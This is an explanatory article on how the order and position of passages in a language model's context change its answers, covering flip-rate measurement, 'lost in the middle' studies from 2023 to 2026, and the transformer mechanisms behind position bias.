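# How the order and arrangement of context change language model judgments

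## What does it mean for a judgment to depend on the order of the context?

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it answers, it uses only its trained parameters and the text it is given, which is called the context. The context can include the question, documents, instructions, and earlier turns of the conversation. A judgment depends on the order of the context if it changes when the same pieces are rearranged.

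In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with freely available weights, "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" and gave it two web pages. One page recommended working out to people with poor cholesterol numbers. The other stated that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". With the favourable page first, the model answered yes with a probability of 1.000. When the pages were swapped and nothing else in the prompt changed, it answered no, and the probability of yes fell to 0.000. The model was near-certain both times, even though the pages contradicted each other. Han and colleagues had switched off its reasoning mode and read the answer from the first word it would produce. Larger models, and models that reason first, may do better.

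### How documents get their order

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, adds one to the text, and repeats. Because the input is a single sequence, anyone who gives a model two documents has to put one of them first. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once, and many collections of documents are far too large to fit in it.

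Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to work around that limit and to supply information from after the model's training. A RAG system searches a collection, puts what it finds into the context, and has the model answer from it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages: indexing the collection in advance, preparing the query, retrieving evidence, and deciding what evidence reaches the model and in what form.

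Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, describe a simple retrieval-augmented generation system. It splits each document into chunks of at most 100 tokens. A second, smaller model turns each chunk, and later the question, into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The system ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question and takes them from the top until it reaches a fixed token limit. It then sends the language model these chunks, most similar first, together with the question.

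Retrieval systems rank passages to choose which ones to include, but the ranking also determines which one the model reads first. A passage's similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether it is true, how recent it is, or what it follows from, and a reworded question or a new embedding model can change the order. The person asking the question does not choose this order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) say that retrieval pipelines, the schedulers that run an agent's tools, and clinical or consumer interfaces set the input order in practice. In newer systems, an agent decides at run time what to search for and how often, so passages may appear in the order of the searches.

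Five documents can stand in 120 different orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. The user sees the answer to one of them.

### Permutation invariance, and when to want it

A model is permutation invariant if its answer depends on the set of passages and not on their sequence. Write q for the question, S for the set of passages, and π₁(S) and π₂(S) for two arrangements of it. The model f is invariant if, for every such pair,

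f(q, π₁(S)) = f(q, π₂(S)).

*Stable-RAG* (2026) sets this goal for retrieved documents but requires only approximate equality, since two answers can differ in wording and agree in substance. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only that accuracy over a whole collection of questions stay about the same in every order. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in one order, and a partly different 800 right in another, meets this weaker condition but not the stricter one, which is what someone asking a single question needs.

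Deduction is the clearest case where a judgment should be invariant to order. From "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", the conclusion C follows whichever premise comes first. Yet *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that shuffling premises changed how well the models of that time reasoned, and that the difference grew with the number of premises. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that read both text and images, and still found none that was strictly invariant. The best, Gemini-Pro 3.1, gave more than one answer to 13.4% of items when given each one in six orders, though some of this variation was random.

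Sometimes, though, the order carries meaning, and a judgment should depend on it. If an office replaces an undated notice giving its closing time as five o'clock with another giving it as six, only the order of the notices shows which is current. Instructions can also build on each other, so reversing "delete the last row, then sort the table" gives a different table. *Chronological Passage Assembling in RAG framework for Temporal Question Answering* (2025) points out that individual passages from a long narrative often fail to convey the story unless the reader gets them in order.

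Laitenberger and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the retrieval step the same and changing only the order of the retrieved chunks, from similarity ranking to their order in the original document. On multiple-choice questions about very long documents, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 93.1%. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024. A current model may be better at piecing together a shuffled story, but it would still lack the information about order that similarity ranking removes.

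Paruchuri and colleagues had to drop 52 of the 70 items in one set of picture questions because the wording referred to an image by its position, such as "the second image". Swapping the images should change the answer to a question like that. It is reasonable to expect a judgment to stay the same under reordering when each passage states its own date and source and none depends on another, as is true of many retrieved passages. When passages don't meet those conditions, someone has to choose their order deliberately.

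### Four things that can change

Order is only one feature of an arrangement, and it is easy to confuse with others. Swapping the two cholesterol pages changes their position. In a longer list, adjacency might also have an effect if a measured page reads differently next to a sensational one, even when its rank stays the same. If the search returns two more pages that deny the benefit of exercise, the mix changes from one against one to three against one. If the denial previously had no source and now appears under the name of a heart clinic, the framing of the same content has changed.

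In a working system, these factors tend to change together. Almost any shuffle of three or more passages gives some of them new neighbours, and retrieving one more passage changes the mix and pushes others down the list. An experiment therefore has to change one factor while holding the others fixed. For example, it can separate order from wording by crossing two orders with two wordings and comparing the four combinations.

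### How to measure the effect

The oldest measure is accuracy by position. The experimenter takes questions with known answers, places the gold document (the one passage that contains the answer) at a set position among distractors, and records the share of correct answers, then repeats the test with the gold document at other positions. Li and colleagues did this with 20 documents and five positions. In older models, accuracy often followed a U-shaped curve, high when the gold document was near the beginning or end and low when it was in the middle.

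The gap between accuracy at the best position and accuracy at the worst summarizes the curve in a single number. Li and colleagues also computed this gap for multiple-choice questions by moving the correct option through each position from A to D. With five solved examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

A small gap can hide changes in individual answers, because it is a difference between averages. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes when only the arrangement has changed. It needs no answer key, so it also works for ratings and moral verdicts. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model changed its answer on about 55% of questions when the options moved. With reasoning enabled, the unevenness of its results across option positions dropped from 5.56 to 0.81, so it hardly favoured any letter, but it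 still changed about 53% of its answers.

Flip rates from different papers are hard to compare because papers count flips differently. Han and colleagues swap the order of two documents and count a flip if the answer changes. Paruchuri and colleagues try six orders and count a flip if any two answers differ, so testing more orders can raise the rate but not lower it.

An answer can change even when the prompt does not, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Even with the randomness setting (the temperature) at zero, a provider's servers do not always return the same answer to the same prompt. The share of answers that change on a rerun is the noise floor, the baseline to subtract from the share that change when the context is reordered.

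Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On a rerun with identical prompts, 60 answers change, so the noise floor is 6%. After a reordering, 90 answers differ from the first run, a flip rate of 9%. Order then explains roughly 3 percentage points, or about 30 answers, though the counts don't show which ones. This estimate is rough because noise can undo a flip that the reordering caused. If noise and reordering act independently, reordering alone would change about 3.4% of the answers. Sampling error matters more. If the two comparisons are independent samples, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to over 5.

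A flip rate published without its noise floor may be mostly noise, because models can change their answers often even when the order stays the same. On a set of hard medical questions with retrieved evidence, Paruchuri and colleagues ran the same order six times and then six different orders. Gemini-Pro 3.1's answers varied on 11% of questions when the order was fixed and 20% when it changed; for Gemini-Flash 3, the rates were 15% and 21%. More than half of each model's raw flip rate therefore appeared without any reordering. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models, comparing two calls with the options in the same order against two calls with the options in different orders. For two of the three, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating did.

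### Repeating and reordering on legal contracts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, made both comparisons for ten configurations: nine language models, some of them recent frontier models, and Jev, a system built for structured choices. Each system judged whether each of 30 confidentiality contracts supports, conflicts with or does not mention the same 17 statements, which makes 510 judgments per run. Each system completed a baseline run, one exact repeat, and one run with the statements shuffled and the contract text unchanged.

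| Configuration | Judgments changed on an exact repeat | Judgments changed after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.8% (4) | 0.8% (4) |
| Jev-1.13.0 | 0.8% (4) | 1.6% (8) |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 2.9% (15) | 5.7% (29) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.7% (14) | 5.9% (30) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 3.1% (16) | 5.9% (30) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 6.5% (33) | 7.3% (37) |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 4.9% (25) | 8.2% (42) |
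| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 5.5% (28) | 8.6% (44) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.0% (0) | 10.0% (51) |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.0% (0) | 16.3% (83) |

Reordering the context changed more judgments than repeating the same prompt in nine of the ten configurations, and this agreement is stronger evidence than any single row. The two small Qwen models are the clearest case. They ran at temperature zero with reasoning off and gave identical judgments when the prompt was repeated, so no visible noise explains the 51 and 83 judgments that changed with reordering. For most of the hosted models, repeating the prompt changed at least half as many judgments as reordering did. The exception among the ten was GPT-6-Astra with high reasoning, which changed four judgments in both tests.

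Zhang and colleagues warn against subtracting one column from the other. Each figure comes from one repeat and one shuffle, and another shuffle could give a different number, so Terra's 33 against 37 is not evidence of an order effect. The shuffle also changed two things at once, since the models had to write their 17 answers in the new order too. Reasoning settings differed between models, so the table does not reliably show which company's model is steadier.

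Reordering changed 51 of Qwen-3.5-9B's judgments, but accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes because gains and losses nearly cancelled, leaving one fewer correct judgment. They did not cancel in a separate test on other contracts, where Zhang and colleagues kept the list of statements fixed and asked for the label of interest last instead of first. Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong. Noise should change answers about equally in both directions, so the imbalance suggests a real effect, though the 90 answers come from only 30 contracts.

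### Order effects in people

Psychologists have studied order effects in people since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of the 1880s. The best-known is the serial-position effect, charted by Bennet Murdock in 1962, in which people recalling a list of words do best on the first few (primacy) and the last few (recency). Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, found a curve of the same shape when GPT-J, an early open model, completed facts from a list of 20 such as "Paul has a guitar". Order also affects judgments of character. In 1946 Solomon Asch read volunteers a list of adjectives describing a person, and those who heard the good traits first formed a better impression than those who heard the bad ones first. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the experiment for three chatbots of 2024, using 200 pairs of job candidates whose traits differed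 only in order. When shown both candidates together, ChatGPT tended to choose the one with the good traits first, Gemini chose each equally often, and Claude refused to choose. When rating each candidate separately, ChatGPT and Claude mostly gave equal scores, but where scores differed, all three chatbots tended to rate the candidate with the bad traits first higher, the reverse of Asch's result. Gemini rated that candidate higher in 59% of pairs and lower in 1.5%.

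## Do models overlook facts in the middle of a long context?

Several leading models of 2023 overlooked facts in the middle of a long context. In *Lost in the Middle*, whose title has become the usual name for the effect, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) moved one relevant document through a list of distractors and found that accuracy often dropped when that document was near the middle. By late 2026, some frontier models find a single, plainly stated fact anywhere, even in a context the length of a long novel. Position still makes a large difference in some languages, and in smaller models when the distractors are closely related to the question.

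### One document among distractors

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, they built a context of 10, 20 or 30 passages. One was the gold document, which contained the answer. The others were the passages that ranked highest in a Wikipedia search for the question but did not contain an accepted answer. They varied only the gold document's position within each context, and counted an output as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

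They also measured two baselines, one with no documents, where a model can only give its prior answer, and one with the gold document alone, where it only has to read off the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both baselines and for five positions of the gold document in a list of 20.

| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
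| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points as the answer moved from the first position to the tenth, then rose about 9 points by the last. This is the U-shaped curve, with both primacy and recency effects. At the tenth position, the model did slightly worse than with no documents, even though the documents contained the answer. With 30 documents, the accuracy of a version with a longer context window fell further, to 50.5%, compared with 56.0% without documents.

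The other three models always did better with the documents than without them. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points across positions, while LongChat-13B dropped 16 points and hardly recovered at the end of the context. The steep, symmetrical U-shaped curve that people associate with the paper fits GPT-3.5-Turbo best.

Liu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the dip in accuracy in the middle of the context. Search results usually come in order of relevance, so a model might have learned in training that the first ones matter most. They shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly for facts at the start and rose slightly for those in the middle and at the end, but the dip remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although every model scored higher on that easier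 version. GPT-4, which they ran on only 500 questions because of the cost, was more accurate than the other models but still had a U-shaped accuracy curve.

A second task used almost no natural language. The context was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every position, but GPT-3.5-Turbo with the longer window fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in the list of 300. When Liu and colleagues stated the key before the list as well as after it, the same model got every item right. Stating the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages barely changed how accuracy varied with position. Giving the target in advance is enough for matching a string, but the model must still work out which of 20 plausible passages answers a question.

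The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, had an advantage only for facts near the end of the context. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters handled facts near the start or the end better than facts in the middle.

### The same test in 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models, using 20 documents and placing the gold document at the same five positions. The models of known size ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. They also tested GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI has not published. They asked 500 questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish.

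In English, with reasoning mode off, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but much shallower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

The multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues uses short exam questions, so the model does not have to find facts in a long context. The test measures whether the model favours a letter or a place in the list. The first option usually had the advantage, and the results did not show a U-shaped pattern. The 56.9-point gap mentioned earlier is how far Qwen3-1.7B dropped when the correct option moved from A to B, with five solved examples in the prompt. Without those examples the gap was 15.3 points, so much of the bias came from the examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in the examples may have been unevenly distributed across the letters.

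The table gives the gap, in points, between the best and worst results. Reasoning mode was off throughout. "Step by step" means the prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step".

| Model | 20 documents, English | 20 documents, average of four languages | Multiple choice, English, direct answer | Multiple choice, English, step by step | Multiple choice, four other languages, step by step |
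|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

### Does scale solve the problem?

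Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size significantly reduces position bias. In their results, the smallest model is clearly the worst in most columns, but the pattern is weak above 8 billion parameters. On the document task, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 have the same average gap, 4.1 points, although DeepSeek-V4 is 200 times larger. In Arabic, Qwen3-8B's gap was 2.3 points and DeepSeek-V4's was 6.2. On multiple-choice questions with direct answers, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

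The pattern is even less consistent across languages. On Chinese multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points, even with step-by-step prompting. Its average gap across the four non-English languages (Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish) was 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 best supports the claim about scale, since its gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. But a model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language, and its size does not predict which language.

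The effect of a model's size is also hard to separate from the effect of its training, because developers tend to train their larger and newer models on more long documents. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through extra training on long texts. At first the model gave the correct answer a low probability when the relevant sentence was 30% to 80% of the way into a text of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank substantially as training went on, though the number of parameters stayed the same. Some differences between models that seem to come from size may therefore come from training.

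### Reasoning before the answer

Asking for reasoning reduced the gap more consistently than size did. The step-by-step sentence reduced the English multiple-choice gap for six of the eight models, including Qwen3-235B, whose gap fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 and slightly widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five examples with worked-out reasoning brought the gap below 4 points for most models, but GPT-5.2's gap grew to 8.1 points, the largest of the eight in that condition.

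Li and colleagues then turned on the built-in reasoning modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in which the models write a long chain of thought before answering. The curves became nearly flat on both tasks, and they call reasoning models "nearly immune to position bias". That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models by one developer. On the multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V4 showed little bias even without reasoning, and its accuracy was lower with reasoning on, perhaps because it overthought easy questions.

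To see how reasoning helps, the researchers examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 28%, it had cited supporting documents but left out the most relevant one. The researchers found no clear reason for the remaining third. This suggests that reasoning helps partly because the model goes back over the documents and compares them before answering.

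Even a flat curve can hide many changed answers, as it did for the Llama model in *A, B, C, or Stable?*.

### How large a gap has to be

The best-minus-worst gap is biased upward. It subtracts the lowest of several scores from the highest, so it is above zero for almost any model, even one that treats all positions alike.

Accuracy can differ between positions by chance, even when the position of the gold document has no effect. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions the same way in every order, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 50 right whenever the documents are rearranged. The best of five positions will then beat the worst by about 1.6 points on average. If 100 questions are left to chance instead of 50, the average gap is 2.3 points. The six largest models in the document test have English gaps of about this size, 2.1 to 2.8 points, so we can't tell much from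 them about whether those models favour any position. Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 6.8 points is much larger than chance produces in these examples.

*Mixing Matters* (2026) provides a baseline for judging position effects. In a control on 200 questions with ten-document contexts, changing only the order of the distractors moved average accuracy by up to 2.3 points. For its main results, the paper uses measures defined in advance instead of picking out extremes. Primacy is accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. The paper then resamples whole questions to estimate the uncertainty in each difference.

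For most models in the results of Li and colleagues, the low point fell in the middle, though by chance it could have fallen anywhere. This is some evidence that a small effect remains, but all the models answered the same questions, so their curves are not independent. The multiple-choice gaps are more reliable because they are based on about 14,000 questions in English and 1,425 in each other language. If the answers to a tenth of the Chinese questions were as random as coin tosses, the expected gap would be under 1 point, compared with GPT-5.2's 20.8.

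A large gap in accuracy between positions can also be misleading. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports how accurately six model variants answered questions about patients' health records, depending on where in the record the answer was. Accuracy was highest (59.5%) for answers 20–30% of the way through and lowest (37.6%) for answers 70–80% of the way through, a gap of 21.9 points. But accuracy averaged 43.2% in the middle of the record (30–70%) and 45.2% elsewhere, only 2 points higher. The paper calls the curve U-shaped, although accuracy was not highest at an edge or lowest in the middle. The 95% intervals around the highest and lowest accuracies are 25 and 29 points wide. If ten positions had that much independent error, the highest would exceed the lowest by about 20 points even if position did not matter.

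### Distractors that look like the answer

Li and colleagues drew their 19 distractors at random from the same dataset. The gold document for a question about a football club might then appear among passages about rivers and composers, where it is easy to spot because it shares words with the question. In the 2023 test, the distractors were the passages a search engine ranked highest. The drop from 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 2 for GPT-5.2 therefore reflects an easier test as well as a better model. The easier test can't explain the whole drop, since the older models dipped with random distractors too.

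Related distractors do more harm than random ones. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced earlier experiments with Llama 2 and MPT, both from 2023. Even one related but wrong passage sharply reduced accuracy, while random passages caused no loss when the gold document was next to the question. With both kinds of distractor, accuracy was highest when the gold document was nearest the question and lowest when it was in the middle.

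The largest recent gaps in accuracy between positions come from a test with retrieved distractors. *Lost at the End* (2026) gave open models that read both images and text questions about images, along with ten retrieved passages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. Across six combinations of model and question set, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher with that passage first than with it last. Accuracy was about as low at the end as in the middle, so the results did not form a U-shaped curve.

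As the gold passage moved from first to last, the share of answers the model took from a distractor rose from 20.8% to 41.8%, and that distractor was typically ranked first or second by the search. The model may have been settling on a strong early candidate, and moving the gold passage down the list puts a rival ahead of it. Random distractors include few such rivals, so a test that uses them would miss most of this effect. These models are fairly small, though, and the result may not hold for frontier models.

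### What happens as the window fills up

Before 2025, tests on much longer inputs gave conflicting results, and one that used about 100,000 tokens found no dip in the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) proposed that position effects depend on the share of the context window that the input fills, rather than on its length in tokens.

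They tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They built each item from a few short statements, such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie". They expanded these into short paragraphs and put them at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They asked one question that a statement answers directly (is Julie younger than Julian?) and one that requires combining two statements (is Samantha younger than Julian?).

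When the input filled up to about half of the context window, models were less accurate on facts in the middle than on facts at the start or end. This dip was deepest when the window was about 38% full for direct questions and 25% full for combined ones. Past the halfway mark, the dip disappeared, mainly because accuracy at the start fell quickly until it was no better than in the middle and sometimes worse. The advantage at the end grew until the window was half full and then held steady. In a nearly full window, accuracy was highest for facts near the end and fell with distance from it. Veseli and colleagues found the same trend in a smaller check with 100 factual questions and Wikipedia pages.

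When a model got the direct question right, it answered the combined one correctly 72% to 82% of the time. When it got the direct question wrong, it answered the combined one correctly 35% to 52% of the time, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. For some models, accuracy on combined questions barely depended on where the facts were in the context, once the direct question was right. Much of the difficulty of reasoning over a long context therefore comes from failing to find the facts.

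Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage at the start weakened when the window was about half full, in models whose windows differ sixteenfold. This supports measuring length as a share of the window. The 2023 data fit that view less well. A prompt with 20 documents averaged 2,946 tokens, about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and 18% of its longer version's. The advantage at the start should have been weaker in the fuller window, but the two versions' accuracies differed by no more than 0.3 points at any position. One explanation is that OpenAI served much the same model under two limits. In that case, the relevant length is the one a model's training prepared it for, and the advertised window is only a rough guide to it.

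Many retrieval systems now rarely fill more than half of the context window. The same 20 passages would take up about 0.3% of a million-token window, far less than the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested.

### Frontier models at the end of 2026

The simplest form of the test has become too easy for some models. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid one sentence in text of 10,000 to 1,000,000 characters, at the start, one third of the way in, two thirds of the way in, or at the end. For example, the sentence might mention that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question would ask who cannot eat fish-based meals. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered correctly in all 240 trials, spread over 15 text lengths, so their accuracy did not vary with the sentence's position.

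Not every recent model did as well. Given the same plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time at 200,000 characters but only 56% of the time at 700,000. A harder version of the question asks who cannot eat Brandade, so the model must also know that the dish contains fish. On this version, accuracy at different lengths ranged from 88% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 56% to 94% for Gemini 3 Flash. Banerjee and colleagues averaged these scores over the four depths, so the scores do not show whether position contributed to the errors.

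Newer models still fail badly when they have to connect many facts. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) filled the context with descriptions of scientific papers and their reference lists, and asked whether a chain of citations links one paper to another. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered no. Every link was in the context, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help. The study tested how well models search through facts, but did not vary where those facts appeared. It does show that a perfect score for finding one sentence is weak evidence that a model uses the whole context well.

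In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on histories of about 400,000 tokens, built from users' activity on social media and in chatbots. They asked the models for personalized answers and recommendations. Accuracy was lower when the earliest supporting evidence was in the middle of the history than when it was very recent or very old. The researchers found this U shape for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

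This dip is only weak evidence that the 2023 effect persists in models of 2026. Jiang and colleagues point out that an interest that first appears early has more time to recur, so the oldest evidence is often the most repeated. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever read a full history in one context. The two Claude models worked as agents that searched files and read small parts of them, and some of the other set-ups read a summary of a few thousand tokens. The dip also appeared in these set-ups, where the model never had the whole history in its context. A fact's position in the context can't explain the dip there, so at least some of it must come from the data or the search.

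The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a long-context test in several languages, accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level questions was highest when the answer was near either end of the document. When the task was to restore a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle. The paper attributes that peak to shallow cues, such as words shared with neighbouring sentences, rather than to better understanding of the middle.

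Developers could show whether their models overlook facts in the middle of a long context by publishing accuracy at each position, but they do not always do so. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) states that the technical report for Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, gives benchmark scores without the diagnostics that would show whether the model uses information equally well across that window.

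## Why does position matter inside the model?

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Parts of that design give the first and last tokens more influence on the output than the middle ones, even before any training. Training can increase this imbalance or largely overcome it. Some of the evidence is causal, because researchers changed one component and found that the effect of position changed too. The rest shows only that two measurements are correlated. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small models with public weights, since outsiders cannot inspect or edit the internals of closed frontier models.

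### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates these vectors. Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. For each token i, the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d).

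Here d is the number of entries in each query vector, and the score qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well token i's query matches token j's key. The exponential formula, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only two tokens are visible and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so this formula alone would ignore word order. Order matters because position encodings, described below, change the scores based on where tokens are, and because the causal mask limits both sums to token i and the tokens before it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that designers use the mask because a model learns by predicting the next token, and without the mask it would have access to that token.

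When a prompt contains two documents, the mask lets tokens in the second document attend to tokens in the first, but not the reverse. Swapping the documents therefore changes the vectors the model computes for both.

### Why stacked layers favour early tokens

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what the mask does over many layers. From the second layer on, each token averages vectors that already contain a mixture of earlier tokens. The first token can influence the last one directly or through any token in between, while a late token has few such routes.

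The first token can end up with the most influence even when no layer favours it. Suppose a two-layer model processes four tokens, and each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After the first layer, position 1 still contains only token 1, but token 1 also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. In the second layer, the last token takes a quarter from each position, so token 1's share of its final vector is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52. The corresponding shares are 0.27 for token 2, 0.15 for token 3 and 0.06 for token 4.

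Wu and colleagues proved that this also happens when attention weights are unequal. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share tends to 1, and the share of every later token shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the model's weight matrices stay bounded, and it relies on softmax weights never being exactly zero. Letting each token see only a fixed number of preceding tokens slows the drift towards the first token but does not stop it.

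Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to test the effect of depth. Each input was a row of eight labelled items, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched a final query. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the row. In the test, they put identical items at two positions and compared the network's accuracy when the earlier one was correct and when the later one was. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more. This is causal evidence, since they varied depth while keeping the task the same, but the networks were far simpler than a language model.

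### Position encodings that weaken distant links

Many position encodings counteract this drift by giving nearby tokens more weight. ALiBi subtracts a penalty of mx from the match score of a token x places back, where m sets the strength of the penalty. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which the Llama and Qwen models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are.

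In a single layer with ALiBi, the weight on a token falls roughly as e^(−mx). Over t layers, however, the number of indirect routes grows with distance, and Wu and colleagues showed that the total influence follows

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx),

where C(t + x, x) is the number of ways to choose x things from t + x. This expression peaks at about x = t / (eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.5, the peak is 9 tokens back in a 6-layer network and 37 tokens back in a 24-layer one. The penalty pulls influence towards the end of the context, and each added layer pulls it back towards the start.

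RoPE favors later positions much less strongly than an explicit distance penalty does, at least when the model relies on the slowly rotating parts of its vectors, as Wu and colleagues assumed. Their results with small networks matched the calculation. Both encodings reduced the advantage of early positions, and the explicit distance penalty reduced it more.

### How residual connections bring back the last tokens

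As Wu and colleagues acknowledged, the theorem wrongly predicts that a very deep model will draw on its first token alone. It also allows for little recency bias. Their proof omitted the residual connection, a standard part of transformers that adds a layer's input to its output. This connection carries part of each token's vector through the layer unchanged.

If each layer in the four-token example keeps half of its input and takes the other half from attention, the last token keeps much of its own content, and influence across positions becomes U-shaped. The last row of the table uses the same mixture in a network as deep as a small language model.

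| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, each keeping half its input | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 layers, each keeping half its input | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With 24 layers, the U shape disappears, so a residual connection alone is not enough to preserve it. Whether it persists depends on how much of its input each layer keeps.

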